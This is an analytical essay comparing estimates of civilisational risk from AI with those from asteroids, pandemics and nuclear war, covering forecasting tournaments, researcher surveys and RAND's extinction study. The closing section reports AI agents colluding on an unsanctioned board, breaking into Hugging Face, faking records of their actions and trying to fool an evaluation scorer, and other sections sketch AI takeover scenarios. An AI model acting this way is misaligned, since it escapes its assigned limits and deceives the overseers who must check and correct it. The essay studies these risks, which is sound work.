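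Engineered pathogens have almost no historical record on which to base a probability. Forecasters knew of one case in the 20th century in which a state killed at least 1,000 people with a biological weapon, Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War. For most of the other questions about biological weapons, the base rate was zero unless a team counted failed attempts or suspected cases. A zero can mean that something is nearly impossible or that few people have yet had the means to do it, and the estimates vary accordingly. Toby Ord gives a 3.3% chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pathogens within a century. The tournament's superforecasters gave a median of 0.012% for human extinction by 2100 from pathogens of any kind. These estimates cover somewhat different outcomes, but the difference is too small to explain a gap of more than 200-fold.

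The phrase "asteroids and pandemics" covers hazards with very different evidence. Anyone who leaves AI off the list because it has no base rate should also leave off engineered pandemics, to be consistent.

### What 200,000 years of survival can show

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put an upper limit on the total extinction risk from nature without listing every hazard. They ask how high the natural extinction rate could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years.

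Suppose the extinction rate, *μ*, is the same every year. The chance of surviving *t* years is then exp(−*μt*). If *μ* were 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be exp(−13.8), or about one in a million. Humans have survived that long, so a rate that high is very hard to believe.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the annual rate for any chance of survival *L*, namely *μ* = ln(1/*L*)/*t*. Setting *L* to one in ten gives 2.3/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* about two million years ago lowers the limit to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. The true rate could be far lower. The chance that the rate is as high as one of these limits is not necessarily one in ten, because it also depends on how plausible that rate was to begin with.

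Humanity's long record of survival might only reflect luck, since nobody would be doing this calculation if humanity had died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by assuming that early humans needed some further step, such as language or writing, before they could study their own past. In their simplest model, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two, however unlikely that step is. This is because, if extinction rates had been very high, the few species that reached science would mostly have done so early and would look back on a short history. The argument fails only if science could not have arisen much sooner than it did. They find that implausible, partly because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe.

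The bound covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen over that whole period. AI did not exist in the Stone Age, so surviving the Stone Age is no evidence about AI. A bound calculated from the date a technology appeared is almost useless. The world has had nuclear weapons for about 81 years without an all-out nuclear war, but a yearly chance of 2.8% would still have left a one-in-ten chance of that. ChatGPT was released about four years ago, and even a 44% yearly chance of catastrophe since then would have left a one-in-ten chance of avoiding one. That bound excludes no estimate that anyone seriously believes. It also assumes a constant risk, although AI systems change every few months.

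Extrapolating from current harms is no easier. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction. But that estimate would be based on today's AI, and people are worried about later systems.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, but admit that this relies far more on speculation. Their main example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy guessed that the odds of nuclear war were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, which is also a guess, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest bound for natural extinction risk.

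### Ord's odds

Ord co-wrote the survival paper and published the best-known set of odds the following year in *The Precipice*. These are the odds of an existential catastrophe, in the wide sense, within about a hundred years.

| Cause | Ord's odds |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural hazards except pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
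| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All causes, including some not shown | 1 in 6 |

The physical record constrains the first three rows, but the row for AI is mostly judgement. Ord started from AI researchers' view that machines had a roughly even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. His total of one in ten therefore implies about a one-in-five chance of catastrophe if such machines arrive. The one in five is based on how hard he thinks it is to align such systems, not on data, and it already allows for some effort to prevent the worst. He says that he aimed for the right order of magnitude and that his figures could easily be three times too high or too low.

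A reader who distrusts Ord's AI estimate might still accept that AI ranks above asteroids. If it were 1,000 times too high, the risk from AI would be 1 in 10,000, still 100 times his figure for asteroids. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, collected other published estimates, and the lowest was 0.0005% by 2120, or 1 in 200,000. Even that is five times Ord's figure for asteroids. The ranking of AI above engineered pandemics is much less secure, because both figures are judgements and differ only by a factor of three.

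### The 2022 tournament

One person's odds may depend as much on the person as on the hazards. The Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some on AI, nuclear weapons or biology and others on existential risk in general. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

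The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, they paid people partly for predicting what other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. They asked about deadly pathogens in a separate survey, in which participants gave no written reasons, to avoid circulating dangerous ideas.

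The table gives the superforecasters' median estimates for the period up to 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

The AI experts were more worried, with median estimates of 12% for an AI catastrophe and 3% for extinction caused by AI. But the superforecasters' estimates are more useful for deciding whether AI belongs on the list, because they were the more sceptical group. They thought an AI catastrophe was about half as likely as a nuclear one and slightly more likely than one from natural and engineered pathogens combined. They ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, at nearly 90 times the risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes.

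The superforecasters and Ord agree on only some of the ratios between these risks, although Hadshar writes that they agree on the ratios. Ord rates AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters rate it about five times as dangerous. The superforecasters also rank nuclear war above engineered pathogens as a cause of extinction, while Ord ranks engineered pathogens far above nuclear war.

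When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. In the final survey, the superforecasters gave nuclear war the largest share only when dividing $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks. They seem to have thought that AI was more neglected than nuclear war but not more dangerous.

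There are reasons to doubt both groups. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. Another noted that about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years, mostly in politics and economics. They did better than the experts at reciprocal scoring, but mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other.

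The institute also found that people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pathogens. If an anxious person estimates the risk from AI and a calm person estimates the risk from pandemics, the gap between their figures may come from temperament, so it is safer to compare figures from the same person.

### Why the two sides did not converge

Months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants, who had money to gain by persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this is easier to explain if people were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong, than if they were carefully weighing clues about the distant future. In support, they report that the people most worried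 about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

The institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of the worried group's drop had nothing to do with the arguments, since three of the six members who lowered their estimates credited the attention policymakers were now paying to AI.

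The two groups differed over what would happen after powerful AI arrived. They could summarise each other's arguments well, and both thought powerful AI about 90% likely by 2100, so neither misunderstanding nor the arrival date explains the gap. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of humans often wiped out less intelligent animals. Its median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding what happens was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group and the sceptics gave fairly similar odds, 40% and 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years.

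The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best they found was whether METR, the evaluator that later investigated the Hugging Face break-in, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even that would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would do more to change their minds than theory would. The break-in is evidence of roughly that kind, although the agents were trying to learn how an evaluation scored them, not to avoid shutdown.

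### How the tournament's forecasts have fared

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On four measures of that progress, including AI reaching gold standard in the mathematics olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups had overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

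Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views about risk in 2100, so the results are no guide to whose view of extinction to trust.

In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters and experts estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, assuming that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. By their own reasoning, faster progress should therefore have made the superforecasters more worried, but still less worried than the experts were before making that assumption. The superforecasters' errors about AI's progress are therefore not enough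 to show that they were wrong about its danger.

### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. It was the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The mean was 9%, because a minority gave much higher figures. The median for an "extremely good" effect was 10%, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

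About 15% of the people invited took part, so the results may be biased if worried researchers were more willing to answer. The *FAQ* by AI Impacts, which ran the survey, argues that any such bias had little effect. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not create the result, but it does not show what the other 85% would have said.

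The wording is a more serious problem. The survey randomly gave each person one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% for the version about AI advances in general and 10% for the version limited to cases where humans could not control the AI. The second figure should not be higher, because every such case is also a case of AI causing the outcome. The group's answers break a basic rule of probability, so they are not measurements.

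Other research suggests that the format can matter far more. The Forecasting Research Institute asked some members of the public for the chance of extinction as a percentage, and others for odds in the form "1 in X" after showing them examples of unlikely events such as death by lightning. The second group's answers were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that nobody has replicated the finding. Experts who already had a figure in mind are probably less easily swayed than the public, but even an effect a thousandth as strong would change their answers by a factor of hundreds.

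Some researchers object to the survey's questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, who declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. AI Impacts says that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before seeing any mention of extinction. But it concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to extinction and how much to disempowerment.

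The newest figures come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) again uses the tournament's definition of catastrophe, but asks for separate estimates under slow and rapid AI progress. If progress is slow up to 2030, leaving AI as a capable assistant, the median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the median is 10% for an AI catastrophe and 15% for a catastrophe from any cause.

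The institute also calculated the share of total risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about 30% with slow progress and 67% with rapid progress. These shares avoid the problem of comparing anxious people with calm ones. But they depend on how each expert classifies catastrophes, since some thought AI would soon play a part in nearly every kind. Counting an AI-assisted pandemic as an AI catastrophe, for example, could raise AI's share without increasing the total risk.

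### Whether the estimates are too unreliable for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use any of these figures for AI. They accept such forecasts for research or private decisions. But a government that restricts what people can do has to justify the restriction to those people, and Narayanan and Kapoor say a probability cannot do that unless someone can explain where it came from.

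"AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" identifies only three ways to support a probability estimate. The first is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but nothing in the past is much like losing control of a superintelligence. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, which works for asteroids because the system is purely physical, whereas the risk from AI depends on inventions and laws that do not yet exist. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which the essay describes as a feeling dressed up as a number. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the high end of the AI experts' estimates for extinction was 12%, while the low end of the superforecasters' estimates was too close to zero to see on a graph of the results.

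A good track record would not solve this, because exaggerating very small risks barely affects a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with confidence under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. The first rule also gives an unsure forecaster reason to aim high, because the penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens is infinite.

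Molly Hickman replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that refusing to give numbers does not stop people from forecasting and only makes their forecasts vaguer. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a judgement about the risk when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, also values numbers because people can use them to track changes in opinion. On 15 December 2021 the site's users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure was 45% on 28 January 2022 and reached 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February.

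The Ukraine example shows that a numerical estimate can be useful for an event with no close precedent, but that event was only weeks away and forecasters had new evidence almost every day, so the example does little to support one for 2100. Hickman's point about vagueness is stronger, because "unlikely" might mean one chance in five to one official and one in a million to another, and those probabilities call for very different policies.

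Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should feed a 10% estimate into a cost-benefit calculation as if it were an accident rate. With eight billion lives at stake, the result would depend almost entirely on that estimate, which could change a hundredfold with different questions or different experts. Hinton's and Christiano's figures have the same defect. But so do estimates for many of the other risks on the list. RAND found estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranging from negligible to more than 80%, and no government treats that range as a reason to ignore nuclear war.

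Some of their other arguments look weaker now. They advised anyone who did use the tournament's figures to trust the forecasting specialists over the AI experts, because past research had found that subject experts were worse forecasters. On the questions whose answers are now known, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the AI experts were less surprised by developments in AI.

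Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that work for a range of possible risks and are helpful even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay asked whether such policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. They put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom, which is a reasonable principle for judging a ban on open models. But that principle gives no reason to assume the risk is at the low end of the range when deciding how much to spend on finding out how large it is.

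### What would make the numbers comparable

Much of the confusion could be avoided by comparing estimates of the same outcome over the same period. Ord's one in ten is the chance of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects by about 2120, the superforecasters' 0.38% is the chance of near-total extinction by 2100, and RAND's return period for asteroids is the average time between impacts, regardless of their consequences. A fair comparison should also separate the chance of an event from the chance that the event ends civilisation, as geologists can do for supereruptions. For AI, that would mean estimating the chance that people lose control of a powerful system, and then the chance that this ends civilisation.

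The estimates should also make the same assumptions about prevention. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that an asteroid estimate normally leaves out human action. If it assumed that people would deflect anything dangerous, the risk would look tiny and nobody would see a reason to pay for the deflection. Human action can't be left out of an AI estimate in the same way, since people build AI and companies make their products controllable partly because customers want that. Forecasters could instead estimate the risk under several stated policies, for example with and without a requirement for outside testing. These estimates would also be more useful to a government than a single figure.

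Surveys can reduce the effects of wording by asking the same people about every hazard and randomly varying whether they answer in percentages or odds. If AI ranked above pandemics in both formats, the ranking would deserve more trust than either set of figures. The tournament's comparison is better than most because it used one group of people, one set of outcomes and one date, but it did not test the odds format on its experts and superforecasters.

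None of this would supply the kind of evidence that astronomers get from small impacts. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a public record of incidents in which systems evaded oversight, graded by severity and compared with how widely people were using such systems. Researchers could then see whether serious incidents were becoming more common and how often small ones grew into larger ones. They could not simply extrapolate to a global catastrophe, as astronomers do from small impacts, because a more capable AI system may behave in ways that its predecessors could not, whereas a 3-kilometre asteroid obeys the same physics as a 30-metre one.

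## Whether AI could cause a catastrophe of that size

To do as much harm as a large asteroid or a severe pandemic, AI would have to act through weapons, disease, the climate or the systems people depend on, or else gain so much power that people could no longer stop it.

How hard it would be for AI to cause a catastrophe depends on the kind of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute sets its threshold at the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. Extinction would mean nearly eight billion deaths, while a permanent loss of control might involve very few. Much of the published argument is about extinction, but a threat can count as a civilisational risk without being able to cause extinction.

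### RAND's study of extinction

To end the human species, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave the survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. *Extinction of the human species* adds that people would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond to it.

RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examines whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread, and they tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill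 everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

The team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause a catastrophe of that size. Nine countries together hold more than 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI fired them all at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not contaminate all the world's usable farmland. Some people would survive and might rebuild.

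In RAND's analysis, disease came closer to being able to cause extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To get the population below 5,000, a pandemic would have to spare fewer than one person in 1.6 million. RAND thought engineered disease might approach that lethality, and that AI could help it spread quickly around the world. But some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them too.

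In the third scenario, an AI deliberately heats the planet. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, since people could move to the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat and stay in the air for centuries or longer. A few hundred million tonnes of them could leave nowhere for humans to live. That is less than the world's annual plastic production, but it would still be very hard to make that much without international monitors noticing.

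So the team did not confirm its hypothesis. Two of the three scenarios might in principle lead to extinction, although Vermeer calls all three "immensely challenging" and says none could happen by accident. The AI would need four capabilities. It would have to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants, and persuade people to help while hiding its purpose. It would also have to keep running after society collapsed, because someone or something would still have to find the last survivors. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

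RAND's result is less reassuring than it first appears because its standard was strict. The team rejected the nuclear scenario as a route to extinction, but a nuclear war would still be one of the worst events in history, and nobody proposes removing it from the list of civilisational risks on the grounds that some people would survive. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people care about its benefits. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting heat-trapping chemicals and watching more closely for pandemics.

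### AI and nuclear war

An AI could help start a nuclear war without seizing an arsenal. According to *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a critical reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, RAND's full report considered three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons and treated two as serious risks. In one, false information misleads the people who have authority to launch. In the other, an AI gains unauthorised control of nuclear systems.

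The deception route requires much less than RAND's four capabilities. If a government relied on an AI system's faulty analysis during a crisis, the system could contribute to a catastrophe without wanting extinction, or anything at all, and without being able to outlast humanity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may also shorten the time people have to respond when something fails. That matters particularly for nuclear weapons, because leaders who believe an attack is under way may have only minutes to decide.

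Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, think swarms of autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, partly because of the cost of making enough of them. They are more worried about nuclear weapons, and describe six ways in which AI used in, around or against nuclear forces and their command systems could make escalation more likely. Enough nuclear weapons already exist for a catastrophe, so AI would only have to contribute to a bad decision. Nobody has a good estimate of how much AI would add to the existing risk of nuclear war.

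### Methods nobody has thought of

RAND studied three familiar threats, but the Existential Risk Observatory points out that a more capable system would have no reason to limit itself to them. On this view, the team was trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than itself, like a beginner playing a strong chess program, who can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them.

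One reader of the Observatory's reply objected that even a superhuman system would have a limited set of tools, and asked for one workable method that RAND had missed. If nobody has to name such a method, the claim that one exists is untestable, because work on known methods could never count against it.

The chess comparison is weaker than it looks. People trust it because they have seen programs win countless games in which both sides start with the same pieces, but nobody has seen an AI compete against humanity, and it would start with almost no resources. Greater intelligence would overcome some of RAND's obstacles more easily than others. The number of warheads limits the damage they can do, however clever the system that fires them. But RAND's view that isolated communities would be hard to reach, and a chemical plant hard to hide from inspectors, is a judgement about what people could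 manage, and a more capable system might manage more. The possibility of unknown methods is therefore a reason to put less trust in RAND's judgement that causing extinction would be "immensely challenging", but it is not evidence that it would be easy.

The Observatory also argues that RAND studied the wrong event, because conquerors seldom kill everyone. German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The same proportion of today's world population would be about a million people. After taking control, an AI could do anything else, including causing extinction, as slowly as it liked.

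But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could occupy the country. An AI would need some equivalent of that army. The Observatory suggests that it could manipulate people through the media or steal money to hire them, which is possible but hard to assess. Still, the objection is right that the study has a limit. RAND deliberately asked about extinction, so its answer does not cover a permanent loss of control that leaves most people alive.

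### Who intends the harm

Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to answer people who hear that AI might kill everyone and ask how. Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Tsimerman is a mathematician. According to Gowers, Tsimerman announced this summer, straight after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety.

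They sort the possibilities by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. Each category comes with a story.

| Who intends to kill | Critch and Tsimerman's example |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots come to dominate the economy and politics, farmland gives way to solar panels and machinery, and people starve |
| States | Automated armies answer each violation of a border with a larger attack, until the war is global |
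| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one company releases lethal pathogens |
| Individuals | Small groups rehearse a worldwide attack in realistic simulations and then carry it out |
| AI | A system trying to avoid shutdown takes power with human allies, and its successors later kill the people they no longer need |

A scenario may fit several rows, so Critch and Tsimerman assign it to the first row that applies. If a government started a war and its AI systems then continued killing on their own, the deaths would fall under states. A case counts as intentional if someone meant to kill some people, even if nobody planned for the rest to die.

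The five categories cover every possibility only because Critch and Tsimerman define them that way. The list would be complete even if nothing on it could happen. Each story therefore has to be plausible on its own, and some are not very plausible. In the first, governments give robots legal rights and political office, then allow agriculture to disappear within a few years while people protest. Those people would have many chances to stop it.

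However, that story exposes a gap in RAND's reasoning. Vermeer says an AI would need to have extinction as its objective, but in the story people die as a side effect. RAND's condition holds for the three attacks it studied, but it may not hold for every way an AI could cause extinction.

Four of the five stories, all except the one about individuals, also depend on machines that can do most physical work. This is close to RAND's condition that an AI must be able to carry on without people, which robots are still far from meeting.

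### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Toby Ord takes an existential catastrophe to be a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and proposes an "accumulative" one alongside it, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a further shock causes an irrecoverable collapse. Greenhouse gases do harm in a similar way, through the buildup of many emissions that each matter little.

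Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, illustrates the idea with an imagined 2040. In it, fake content has made public debate nearly impossible. Attackers use insecure household devices to disrupt power grids, and AI has made bioterrorism easier. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. Governments respond to unrest with more surveillance, which causes more unrest. None of these problems would end civilisation alone, but each makes the others harder to repair, so a shock that a healthy society would absorb could spread from one system to the next.

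This version does not require superintelligence, so it will appeal to people who doubt that anyone can build it. Richards and colleagues wanted governments to address present harms before the risk of extinction, but if Kasirzadeh is right, work on surveillance or disinformation is partly work on existential risk.

The accumulative hypothesis makes a better case for a global catastrophe than for an existential one. It is difficult to show that damage would build up faster than societies could repair it. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and leaves others to work out where the critical threshold lies. Without knowing that, it is hard to tell a society close to collapse from one in temporary decline. It is also unclear why the collapse would be permanent. Unlike an AI takeover, it might leave no hostile system to prevent a recovery, and people have rebuilt after terrible wars and plagues.

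### Engineered pandemics and double counting

If someone uses AI to help make a pathogen, the deaths could count under engineered pandemics, AI, or both. Critch and Tsimerman's ordering would put a lone attacker's pandemic under individuals and reserve the last category for an AI that acted without any human intending to kill. Each event then falls into one category, but the category doesn't show how much AI contributed to a human attack.

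The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, estimates how much AI could add to the risk of an epidemic caused by people. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether on purpose or by accident. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

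Most participants expected AI to reach that standard after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the extra risk. In another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a dangerous virus, the median estimate of the yearly risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against users trying to get round restrictions and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. If those yearly figures stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 12% without the safeguards and 4% with them.

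The estimates also offer a way to avoid double counting. With AI matching the virologists, the total risk is 1.5% a year. Someone who entered all of it under pandemics and again under AI would get 3%, which is twice the real figure. They could instead put 0.3% under pandemics and the extra 1.2% under AI. More generally, for any two overlapping risks,

P(*A* or *B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A* and *B*).

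The split is not always so neat. The Federation of American Scientists treats risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability multiplied by consequence, and says AI may affect all three at once. If AI raised each by 20%, the total would rise by 73%, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 1.73. Three separate increases of 20% add up to only 60%. The other 13 points come from the combination, and there is no rule for dividing them among the factors. Similarly, better screening and better-protected models might each stop the same attack, so the risks that each could prevent may add up to more than the risk that exists. When deciding where to spend money, it is safer to ask how far each measure would lower the total risk than which heading that risk belongs under.

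More fundamentally, an epidemic with 100,000 deaths is not a civilisational catastrophe. The institute's threshold is 800 million deaths, 8,000 times higher. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers lone attackers and estimates that AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the extra 0.85 percentage points implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, which is still far below the threshold. An average can hide a small chance of something far worse, and the estimated damage is higher where AI also helps discover new viruses. These studies therefore support the claim that AI could make epidemics more frequent, but they provide much less evidence that it could make one large enough to threaten civilisation.

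Written tests may also exaggerate the help AI gives, because making a pathogen takes practical skill. Researchers at Active Site tested in a 2025 randomised trial whether access to language models improved people's laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. Superforecasters had predicted those results better than specialists in biosecurity or virology.

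Several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out the danger that the models could give novices meaningful help, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for governments. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the review leaves it very uncertain how much this raises the real risk.

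### Loss of control and the Hugging Face break-in

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that current AI systems did not pose an immediate risk of acting outside human control. People from different camps contributed to their review. Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group, and Hinton, Russell and Narayanan were among the senior advisers, although none of them necessarily agrees with all of it.

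The review separates what a system can do from what it tends to do. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It could still navigate, but it had learned the wrong goal. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right without improving the answers.

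The risk also depends heavily on where people use a system, including the importance of the equipment it can affect, the channels it can use and the permissions it has. A customer service chatbot has few ways to copy itself to other computers, but a system with access to cloud computing has more. Bengio and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether present behaviour would develop into a loss of control as AI improves. They also found no settled threshold at which a model would become too dangerous to use without mandatory protections.

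Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, is the fullest outside account and is based on six days at OpenAI's offices. The company had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible. The roughly 1,200 agents that found the unsanctioned message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. They assigned one another work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in, although agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignments.

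This is good evidence that agents can organise on a large scale without being asked, and that nominally separate agents may not stay separate. It also weakens the idea that one faulty agent was to blame, since nearly all the agents that could join did. The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. The investigators found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, and all of these entries appeared to be small tests.

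But the agents were trying to pass an evaluation. The investigators found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked so they could fool it, and saw no sign that the agents falsified records to deceive people. The agents spent much effort trying to defeat a check that did not exist. They found no general way to beat the scorer during the period investigated, and activity fell sharply when a large share of the runs ended, for reasons the investigators could not establish. The agents still depended on computers that a company owned and could turn off.

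The agents partly met one of RAND's four conditions. They made progress at concealment, but they recruited other agents instead of people, controlled no weapons or factories, could not support themselves and did not have extinction as a goal.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, sees the incident as much closer to the real danger. Platformer quotes her as saying it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route that starts with agents taking over an AI company. If people kept supplying the computers and handing over more of the company's work, the agents would not need robots or an economy of their own, at least at first. This answers the point about dependence better than an appeal to unknown methods does. The percentage is harder to interpret, because nobody can measure the distance to a takeover and the remaining steps may be the hardest.

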